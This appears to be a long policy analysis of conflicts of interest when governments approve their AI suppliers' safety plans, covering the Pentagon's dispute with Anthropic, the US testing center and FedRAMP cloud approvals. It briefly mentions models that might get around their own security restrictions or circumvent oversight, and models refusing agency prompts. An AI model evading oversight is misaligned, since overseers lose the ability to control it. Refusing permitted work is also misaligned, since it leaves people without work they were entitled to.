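# Conflicts of interest when governments certify the safety plans of their own AI suppliers

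## How a public body comes to approve its own AI supplier's safety plan

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) from a small group of companies. Those companies also write the safety plans that set out the dangers of their systems and the safeguards they promise. Laws, contracts and security programs sometimes require a public body to read a plan and declare it adequate. If that body already uses the product or is waiting to use it, it is a buyer-certifier, a purchaser that also approves its supplier's plan. Its staff may be honest and able, but they work for an organization that would prefer to see the plan approved.

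### Three roles and one agency

*Conformity Assessment Basics*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the parties involved in checking a supplier's claims into the supplier, the purchaser or user, and an independent party with no interest in the transactions between them. It lists government separately because governments also check products against their own regulations. A department that checks a product and also buys it is acting as both government checker and purchaser.

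California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) tells the Departments of General Services and Technology to recommend certifications in which AI vendors explain their safeguards. It also gives them a part in widening state employees' access to generative AI tools, and a demanding certification could slow that work.

US federal guidance does not rule out an agency approving its own supplier's safety plan. According to *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), an agency should manage and oversee its own checking program and may also be the approval authority. The agency decides how independent the checkers must be by weighing the perceived risk against the cost of demonstrating that a product meets the requirements. Carnahan and Phelps offer ten questions to help with that judgment, on matters such as the industry's record, legal penalties, product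 liability and the likelihood of a recall, but none covers whether the agency is itself a customer. An agency that judges the risk low and accepts less independent checking may therefore get its own product sooner.

### What a safety plan contains, and what people do with it

A California statute on the largest AI developers, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives an official list of contents. It covers companies with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a plan that describes how it

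- draws on national, international and industry standards;
- sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applies mitigations once a model may have reached them;
- reviews those mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- uses third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
- updates the plan;
- protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
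- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- governs itself so that these processes actually happen;
- manages the risks of its own internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight.

"Catastrophic" here means materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, so a plan can satisfy the statute without addressing how the largest public customer uses the model.

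Companies' safety plans differ in what they include. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the plans of twelve developers as they stood in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the plan. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to testing models in a way that would not underestimate their capabilities. A reviewer therefore has to decide which omissions matter, and an interest in the outcome can influence that decision even if no one breaks a rule.

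Certifying a safety plan involves several different acts. *Self Declaration and Attestation* (Merkel, 2021) separates them by asking how the product should perform, how we know that it does, who says so, and whether it will still do so next week. A supplier *attests* when it states that it meets a requirement. Someone else *reviews* the plan when they read it and its evidence and judge whether the safeguards are adequate. *Testing* means trying the system itself. *Certification* is a reviewer's formal statement that the plan, or the system it covers, meets a stated requirement. Approval and authorization are forms of certification.

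Standards bodies use the word "certification" more narrowly. StandardsPortal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches* allows a buyer to test a product but reserves certification for independent parties. *Attestation*, from the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, reproduces the international definition of attestation. A note to that definition calls a supplier's statement a declaration and an independent party's a certification, but there is no corresponding term for a buyer's statement. The same entry cautions that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

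A supplier can attest to its safeguards without a government test, and a government can test a system without approving it. California's proposed vendor certifications are attestations. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes them as self-certification, though a vendor that misrepresents its safeguards could face liability for false claims. The US Commerce Department's AI testing center, called the AI Safety Institute before June 2025 and then CAISI until autumn 2026, normally tests systems without approving them. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Yet nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on its results, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. An agency can also approve a system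 without testing it, by certifying it on paper alone.

### Whose conflict it is

A conflict of interest is a risk of undue influence, and it exists whether or not anyone is actually influenced. The familiar form is personal, such as when an official who reviews a plan owns shares in the supplier, used to work there, or hopes to work there. Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest*, a page on medical ethics, quotes an Institute of Medicine report that lists professional advancement, recognition and favors to friends or colleagues along with financial gain.

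An institutional conflict belongs to the organization. The Columbia page ties it to the financial interests of the institution or its senior officials, which suits a university hospital with patents and donors but is too narrow for a government buyer. An agency that needs a product has a deadline, a budget it has already committed, and perhaps thousands of staff who use the system every day, even though it owns no stock in the product. The staff's reliance on the system is a form of lock-in, and it makes refusal harder each month the product stays in service.

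An agency's mission can also give it a stake in a supplier's success, even if it buys nothing. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rebuilt the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), he said it would "evaluate and enhance" American AI innovation while keeping the systems secure (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). An agency told to enhance the innovation it evaluates has some reason to hope for good results.

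An outside assessor's conflict of interest differs from that of an agency that needs the product or an official who owns shares in the supplier. An assessor chosen and paid by the supplier may lose its next contract if its report is harsh.

Recusal, the removal of a conflicted person from a decision, works for an official who owns shares in the supplier because a colleague without shares can decide instead. But the colleague has the same deadline, the same superiors and the same users waiting, so the agency's own conflict remains. The agency can only pass the plan to another body, which needs the skill to judge it and the legal authority to approve or reject it.

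How much it helps to transfer a safety plan from the buyer to a reviewer depends on how separate the two are. In the closest arrangement, one office buys the product and signs the approval. In a more separate one, two offices of the same agency divide the work. For example, the General Services Administration, a central federal buyer, also houses FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies. FedRAMP's reviewers have their own supervisor but share an agency head with the buyers. The separation is greater still when the buyer and reviewer are different agencies with no common superior below the president or the cabinet.

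CAISSI is in that last position, and its record in 2026 is a fair test of how much the distance matters. In April the White House asked the center's new director to resign after a few days. In June administration officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would work under two officials whom Lutnick had already invited to co-manage the center. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).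 Critics quoted in that article feared that the White House could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the center prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Most of this rests on anonymous sources. None of the reports describes an altered finding, and according to the June account, the order to stop publishing was motivated by national security, not purchasing. Still, the buying agencies and the testing center answer to the same White House, which intervened in the center's leadership and publications even though the center is separate from those agencies.

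### Two directions of bias

The buyer may approve the plan too easily because it wants the product, and refusal would mean delay or a costly switch to another supplier. It may lower its standard to fit the plan as written, by accepting thin evidence or by granting approval on conditions that it later fails to enforce.

A buyer may also press for weaker safeguards, because some of them limit what it can do with the product. In a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over limits on military use, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The business news site PYMNTS noted that this effectively barred military contractors from using Anthropic's technology in defense-related work. Such pressure can change the plan before a reviewer sees it. A competent reviewer may then find that the plan meets the requirement, even though the supplier has removed the safeguard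 that the buyer disliked.

A ministry that puts its own data into a model has every reason to demand good cybersecurity, and it would suffer directly if the system failed at its task. But its interests differ from the public's on safeguards that restrict the customer, such as limits on use or a supplier's right to suspend service, and on harms to people outside the agency. A buyer that also certifies the safety plan can therefore be strict on some parts of it and lax on others, and an outsider who sees only a single verdict of "approved" cannot tell which parts were held to a strict standard.

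### How to recognize a rubber stamp

Rubber-stamping means approving plans that a competent reviewer without a stake would have refused or sent back. It is hard to measure because that reviewer's decision is hypothetical, so people often use the approval rate instead.

The approval rate can be badly misleading. Suppose suppliers submit 100 plans, then withdraw 10 and repair 25 because of the reviewer's objections. If the reviewer approves the remaining 90, the recorded approval rate is 100 percent, the same as if the reviewer had signed all 100 without reading them.

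A similar dispute arose over the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on US government requests for secret surveillance. Press reports had cited an approval rate above 99 percent as a sign that the court was lax. Walton (2013), the presiding judge, told the Senate in *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that the figure counts only final applications. The government normally submits a draft about a week ahead, a staff attorney analyzes its weaknesses, and the judge signals a likely ruling. The government may then amend the application or drop it. Over three months in 2013, 24.4 percent of matters ended with substantive changes after the court had asked questions or acted. Walton also noted that courts declined 5 of 13,593 applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps from 2008 through 2012, a higher approval rate than his own court's.

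That defense has limits. The court counted its own interventions, and Walton conceded that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. A reviewer can also require many small changes and still miss a serious flaw.

Re-review by a second body comes closer to the definition. The US Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) re-examined 29 surveillance applications that the same court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. The Justice Department then told the court of 209 errors in them, 4 of which it considered material. The inspector general found over 200 other instances where the FBI's accuracy file did not support a statement in the application, although the FBI and the department later found support elsewhere. Of more than 7,000 applications, 183 had accuracy files that were missing in whole or in part. These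 files exist so that someone at the FBI checks each factual claim before it goes to a judge. A judge relying on that check is in much the same position as a certifier relying on a supplier's signed attestation.

Even so, the audit did not show that the court was rubber-stamping applications. The legal publication Lawfare observed that most of the mistakes were technical and that none affected the ruling on any application. The number of errors shows how far a reviewer could trust the papers, but someone still has to ask whether the court would have refused an application if its papers had been correct.

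For AI, the closest equivalent to re-review is a second government testing the same model. Transformer noted in July 2026 that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI's testing may have been less thorough, or its findings may just not have been disclosed, since its agreements with developers also cover testing in classified settings.

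Later incidents are a rough measure of review quality, because they show up only after harm has occurred, are rare even where review is poor, and can follow a good review. Cases where a superior overruled staff are more informative. If the technical reviewers recommended refusal and a superior approved the plan anyway, the file contains both the decision and a competent opinion against it. This measure works only if reviewers write down their opinions and the agency keeps them, as the surveillance court does with its attorneys' analyses, and it fails where staff have learned not to object.

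### Three families of design

Recusal and structural independence are two of the three kinds of proposals to reduce rubber-stamping. Recusal removes the conflicted official from the review, so it can address that person's shares or job prospects but not the agency's need for the product. Structural independence gives the reviewer a different chain of command, budget and appointment process from the buyer. In theory this resolves the agency's conflict of interest, but it is unclear how high up in government the separation has to go.

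An agency can delegate all or part of the review to an outside body, such as a licensed private assessor. US federal policy already leans toward delegation. The White House budget office's circular on the subject, which Carnahan and Phelps summarize, directs agencies to consider whether private-sector assessment would serve their needs. Delegation takes the decision away from people who want the product, but an assessor that the supplier picks and pays has its own conflict of interest, because it wants the supplier's business.

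## What has happened where governments buy and vet AI

Ordinary AI purchasing leaves few public records. The US Department of Defense (called the Department of War by the administration and in the court papers) is an exception in its dealings with Anthropic, because the company sued and the lawsuits made emails, internal memos and a list of earlier approvals public. This record is skewed because it covers a supplier that refused its customer's terms. Companies that accepted the terms had no reason to sue, and their negotiations remain mostly private.

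### The Pentagon as customer and approver

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements of the same size that summer. Defense and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers.

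The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how several offices had approved Anthropic or its product, Claude. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, the General Services Administration and the Pentagon authorized Claude for the most sensitive unclassified cloud work. The Pentagon identified no supply-chain risk in the company before March 2, 2026.

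The Pentagon also has the technical means to test the models it buys and certifies. Each time Anthropic supplies a new model, the department and the cloud companies that host it run security tests and their own evaluations before they approve it for operations. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic answers questions and requests but neither runs nor supervises the evaluation. This account rests on evidence that Anthropic submitted and the government did not rebut.

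The military's copy of Claude also has fewer safeguards than the public's. The commercial version has three layers of protection: training that steers the model toward human values and intentions, software that detects harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervenes, and a usage policy that customers agree to follow. In Claude Gov, the detection software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy is purely contractual, because Anthropic cannot enforce it technically or directly see what the Pentagon does with the model. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version of the policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A company's public safety plan may therefore not describe the system its largest customers use.

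### "Any lawful use"

In fall 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

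Anthropic's reasons were partly political and partly technical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI enables a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. A reviewer could test the claim about reliability. The "lawful use" clause does not address reliability, because it covers only whether a person's order is legal, and an unreliable model can kill the wrong people while carrying out a legal order.

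The Pentagon answered that the choice did not belong to a supplier. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should direct the armed forces, and that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also complained that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. An officer in the middle of an operation may not have time for that call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the argument more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepted that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objected to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on.

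This argument is strong on the question of authority. A company whose product the military cannot easily replace could use its terms of service to impose a policy that Congress never passed. The argument fits the facts of the dispute less well, because Anthropic could not shut down or alter a deployed model, the limits existed only as written terms, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. It also leaves open whether Claude was reliable enough for the uses that Anthropic wanted to exclude.

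Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's capabilities, called the company's concerns "understandable", and said that many other Pentagon vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security and shut it out of defense work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

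His remark about other vendors matters to anyone designing a review because a buyer with several suppliers can choose whichever one promises the fewest restrictions, even if no reviewer lowers a standard.

### The negotiator writes the risk assessment

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal papers followed on March 3.

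The law that Hegseth cited, section 3252 of Title 10, requires the secretary to consult procurement and other relevant officials, to find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to notify Congress. The Pentagon's own regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. That official has no contract to negotiate, which makes the assessment somewhat independent, though it is still done inside the department.

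The Pentagon did not follow it. The under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer jointly recommended the designation and attached a four-page memo by Michael, dated March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the result. The case against the supplier therefore came from the office that buys, the office that runs the department's computer systems, and the man who had just failed to close the deal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the file about which less intrusive measures the department had considered.

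Michael's reasoning drew heavily on the negotiation. He wrote that Anthropic had gone from a manageable business matter to an unacceptable threat during the talks because of its insistence on terms stricter than the law, its supposed demand for a role in approving operations, and its hostile manner in the press. He also warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war. The government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic had access to deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

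The person who wanted the contract term also wrote the assessment of the company that refused it, and counted the refusal as a risk. This is better evidence of an institutional conflict than any of the insults both sides published, because it does not require guessing at anyone's motives.

If Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, is right, the Pentagon condemned a supplier that a competent reviewer with no stake in the outcome would have left alone. That would be the opposite of rubber-stamping. A buyer's interest can therefore lead to an unjustified refusal as well as an unjustified approval, depending on how the negotiations are going. Either error can mislead an outsider who relies on the buyer's verdict.

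There is evidence of lock-in here too. Hegseth's announcement called for Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and a March 5 memo gave the department's components 180 days to remove a product that its leaders had just declared an unacceptable risk. At the health department, an alert sent three days after the president ordered staff to stop using Claude told them to work out what depended on it and look for alternatives.

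### Where the lawsuits stand

Anthropic sued twice because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. Challenges to designations under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic won the first case and lost the second.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
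|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10 | FASCSA |
| Source of the risk, under that law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Position in early December 2026 | Judgment for Anthropic, with a permanent injunction | Designation in force, request for rehearing pending |

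Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a hearing, and exceeded the statute. Her order sets aside the section 3252 designation, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the instructions that nine agencies had issued to carry out the president's directive. The Pentagon may still decline to buy Claude, as the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) pointed out. The government's 60 days to appeal ran out in late October. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), written after the September ruling, reported no further action in the California case. An earlier appeal, against Lin's March preliminary injunction, has been on hold since April at both sides' request.

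The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation and later upheld it. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. No ruling had appeared by early December. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favored the executive, and expects it to rehear this case.

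The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. The court read FASCSA as requiring no such motive and asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. The evidence it accepted was thin but real. Claude had refused prompts from researchers at one agency, and the government said that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of the terms of use. The department feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate mid-operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, two of the three judges had already suggested that the unpredictability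 of AI tools and the government's distrust of the vendor might together be enough. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also requires malicious intent.

The courts disagree on the facts. Lin found that the government would not have acted as it did without the wish to make an example of Anthropic for its public stance, whereas the appeals court found no causal link between the company's public statements and the designation. The appeals court's finding is more troubling for anyone who wants suppliers to write strict safety plans because, if it is right, the government excluded Anthropic over the safeguard itself and did so lawfully. If Lin is right, the government broke the law by punishing speech, and courts can stop it. The appeals court also held that the Pentagon's failure to follow FASCSA's required procedures was harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit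 Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) discusses how far the appeals court's reasoning extends. The court found that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates to it. Every AI developer trains its models, so the same finding could be made about any of them. A developer's lawyers will see the risk of writing a limit on use into a safety plan, and some limits may be dropped before a reviewer sees the plan. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without findings or process. Their testimony is a prediction by interested parties, however, and doesn't show how many safeguards developers have withdrawn.

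### Other suppliers and other models

Pentagon documents reported on by Udinmwen (2026) in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* suggest that the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a system that would rarely refuse a military user. The contract language is in dispute, and a request would not show what OpenAI delivered. Still, the documents suggest that the pressure was not limited to one company's dispute with one administration.

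OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that The Information published and the government later filed in court, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that agreement as "safety theater". His company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his opinion is weak evidence without the contract or a test of the system. An independent reviewer could have determined whether he was right.

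Some refusals are not worth keeping, and a buyer that asks for a looser safeguard may be right about its own expertise. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its prompts. Public health researchers have good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, and a filter built for the general public can block those questions. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. Nothing in the court file suggests that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or careless. Reviewers need a way to distinguish the CDC's request from one that shifts risk onto outsiders, and the buyer is badly placed to make that judgment about its own request.

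The US government sought to use Anthropic's Mythos models and restricted them in the same months. In April 2026, while the Pentagon's designation was under challenge, the company briefed senior officials on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. The White House budget office was preparing protocols for other agencies to use it too. In June the administration placed export controls on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, saying the models might get around their own security restrictions. A few weeks later it agreed on guardrails with Anthropic and lifted the controls, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

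That may have been a review that worked, with an objection, a fix and an approval, much like the surveillance court's dealings with the Justice Department. It could also have been a quick settlement by a government that wanted the model. The speed is consistent with either explanation. Someone outside the deal would have to test what the guardrails changed to determine which is right.

### The testing center after 2025

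CAISSI does not buy the models it tests, so it is the closest thing the United States has to a separate examiner. But it depends on the companies' cooperation, and a company that dislikes its results can stop cooperating. Its relations with developers began with voluntary commitments under President Biden, when leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the new AI Safety Institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports.

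Turnover among the center's directors has added to this weakness. The director whom the administration removed within days in April 2026 had reportedly given up his equity in Anthropic, the standard remedy for a personal conflict of interest, but he lost the post anyway. His removal came weeks after the president had denounced Anthropic, though whether his past employment there was the reason is not public. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute now also serves as acting director, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News in November.

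In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its assessments. The halt matters more to outsiders than the turnover does. When the reports were public, a developer, a foreign institute or a university could compare them with its own results and notice an odd omission. Now outsiders can't tell whether a finding has been softened to please an agency. The administration cited national security, and some results, such as a working method for building a weapon, should stay secret. But that justifies withholding particular passages more easily than withholding every report.

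Some people hope that informal reporting to the White House will bring the center prominence and money, and that hope is reasonable. The center has $10 million a year and no legal authority, so it could be independent and still have no effect on what agencies buy. An examiner whose results reach the president's staff may at least delay a bad purchase. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company may want a capable examiner because customers value a good result from one more, or because a friendly federal examiner could prevent a stricter law. OpenAI's lobbying is consistent with either motive.

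The case for closeness would be stronger if the White House were neutral. In February the president ordered every agency to drop Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the center tests, and the government is still defending a designation of the company in court. A favorable finding on a new Claude model would embarrass the government's lawyers, and an unfavorable one would help them. Informal reporting also leaves fewer documents for an inspector general or a court to examine later.

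The White House and AI companies have already discussed safety and purchasing together. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the administration and the companies were working on undisclosed safety measures while the companies offered ideas meant to keep federal contracts flowing. Lawmakers criticized the approach as ad hoc. In September the companies' chief executives signed a voluntary accord that relies on self-policing, and by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

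Britain has a milder version of the same arrangement. Its AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. The OpenAI memorandum covers both using the company's models in public services and sharing more technical information with the institute. One minister is therefore responsible for promoting the supplier's product in government and for the body that tests it. Yet the developers have credited the institute in their own reports with finding several vulnerabilities, so sharing a department has not stopped it from finding faults or stopped those faults from becoming public. The institute is also much better funded than CAISSI, and it does not approve models. Those two differences may explain its record better than its position within the department does.

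### Civilian agencies

The court file from the Anthropic case also shows how civilian agencies responded when the president told them how to view a supplier. On February 27, the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, and announced that it stood with the president. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. On February 28, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a pending request to authorize a Claude model, saying its use was strictly prohibited. Over the next week, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several offices of the Commerce Department, which houses the testing center, also shut off access.

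The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's denial matters here because it was a certification decision, made by a body with more experience of safety review than almost any other in the federal government. Someone at the commission had asked for approval of a specific model. The commission denied the request a day after a social media post and gave the post's conclusion as its reason. The denial shows that a reviewer can have its verdict decided from above within a day, even when it sits in a different agency from the buyer and has its own mission and budget. It does not show that the commission reviews AI badly in ordinary times, since agencies must obey a presidential order that looks lawful.

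In ordinary times a civilian agency works under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memo sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency must

- test the system before use and write an impact assessment;
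- monitor it afterwards and train the staff who operate it;
- keep a human able to intervene;
- give people a way to appeal a decision that harms them.

The agency carries out all of these steps itself. M-25-21 calls for a review by someone who did not help develop the system, but that person can work for the same agency, under the same head. An agency official then accepts the remaining risk.

The agency's chief AI officer may also waive a safeguard for a particular system by finding in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or that it would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations. The first ground is defensible, but the second makes the agency's need for the product a reason not to check it. The officer who judges whether a safeguard is an unacceptable impediment is also responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI and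 removing impediments to it.

Agencies must report their waivers to OMB and publish a summary, which gives auditors a starting point. But a count of waivers would be only a lower bound on the safeguards that agencies skip, because an agency needs no waiver if it decides that its system is not high-impact, or if it runs a hasty test and signs the assessment. To measure rubber-stamping, an inspector general would have to draw a sample of systems, including those that the agency had classified as not high-impact, and assess them again from scratch.

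In December 2025, OMB added memorandum M-26-04 on large language models to carry out an executive order on political bias in AI. It requires agencies to buy only models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Most of the evidence comes from the vendor. An agency collects the vendor's acceptable use policy, summary documents on the model and guidance for users, and may ask for the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations. The memo discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. A small agency without AI specialists will therefore often be reading the vendor's own account of its tests.

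Self-evaluation of this kind is inexpensive and fast, and it works best where the buyer would notice the fault anyway. An agency's staff will soon see whether a chatbot gives slanted answers, and they can complain. They are much less likely to notice a model that assists an attacker once in ten thousand conversations, and M-26-04 was not written to catch that. Oddly, the documents civilian agencies must collect include the acceptable use policy, while Hegseth's clause requires military suppliers to give up any limit in such a policy that is stricter than the law.

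### Officials with stakes of their own

Personal conflicts feature less in this record than institutional ones. The best-documented case concerns David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. A federal criminal statute bars officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances, but the White House gave Sacks written waivers that year so he could work on both subjects while still holding some investments in those industries. He advised on policy and did not approve any supplier's safety plan, so the case is not direct evidence about certification.

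The statute lets the government waive the bar if the official's holdings are not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's services. Whoever appointed the official makes this judgment, and an employer who has recruited someone for knowledge of an industry usually wants that person at work. The employer therefore also has a conflict of interest when deciding whether to grant the waiver, as does the officer who decides on waivers under M-25-21 and is charged with spreading AI.

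The Pentagon wanted a contract term, and the official responsible for getting it also wrote the risk assessment. Neither Hegseth nor Michael needed a stake in an AI company to act as they did in February and March. A rule barring contract negotiators from risk assessments would have excluded that official, whereas recusal rules based only on shareholdings would not have. The existing regulation already came close to such a bar by assigning the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

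## Security approval of cloud services for federal buyers (FedRAMP)

US agencies have been approving the security plans of their cloud suppliers since 2011, and the record is longer and better documented than the one for AI. A cloud service is computing that a company runs in its own data centers and customers use over the internet. In 2011 the Obama administration told agencies to move to such services wherever they could, and it set up FedRAMP so that agencies buying the same product would not each have to vet it from scratch. A cloud supplier's security plan serves the same purpose as an AI developer's safety plan, but it covers break-ins and leaks rather than what a model might do.

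### From the supplier's plan to a federal listing

*Cloud Computing Security* (2019), an audit by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes who does what in FedRAMP approval. The usual route to approval has four steps.

1. The supplier writes a system security plan describing the controls it is responsible for, such as encryption, and a summary that divides the duties between itself and the customer.
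2. An outside assessor tests the controls and reports weaknesses. FedRAMP approves the assessment firms, but the supplier hires and pays the one that examines it.
3. A sponsoring agency that wants the product reads the plan, the test report and the supplier's list of promised repairs. One of its officials then signs a letter accepting the remaining risk.
4. FedRAMP's own office reviews the whole package and lists the service as authorized. Other agencies can reuse the package, although each must still sign its own letter.

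Until recently, a joint board of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA) also reviewed cloud services, but this route was slower. Officials told GAO that the board's reviews seemed more detailed than those of individual agencies. Agencies mostly used the quicker route. Between June 2017 and July 2019, authorizations based on an agency's review rose from 235 to 609, while those based on the board's rose from 155 to 317.

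An agency could start using the product after the third step, before FedRAMP had reviewed it. FedRAMP, the central reviewer, had the least stake in the product but reviewed it last, when the first customer already depended on it.

### The Justice Department goes first

In March 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica described how this process handled GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. Its reporters used internal memos, emails, logs and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

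Some Justice Department officials were nervous about who might gain access to court and law enforcement records in the cloud, but the department's technology specialists recommended GCC High. After an assessor hired by Microsoft examined it and the department did its own evaluation, Melinda Rogers, the deputy chief information officer, approved it in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. Her approval also put GCC High on FedRAMP's public marketplace as "in process". The listing was free advertising, and other agencies took it as a sign that the product met federal standards.

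The conflict at this step was institutional, since the Justice Department wanted a new system and also judged whether its security plan was good enough. The department may still have judged carefully. It regarded the cloud as an improvement on its old data centers, and Rogers stands by what she calls a rigorous evaluation.

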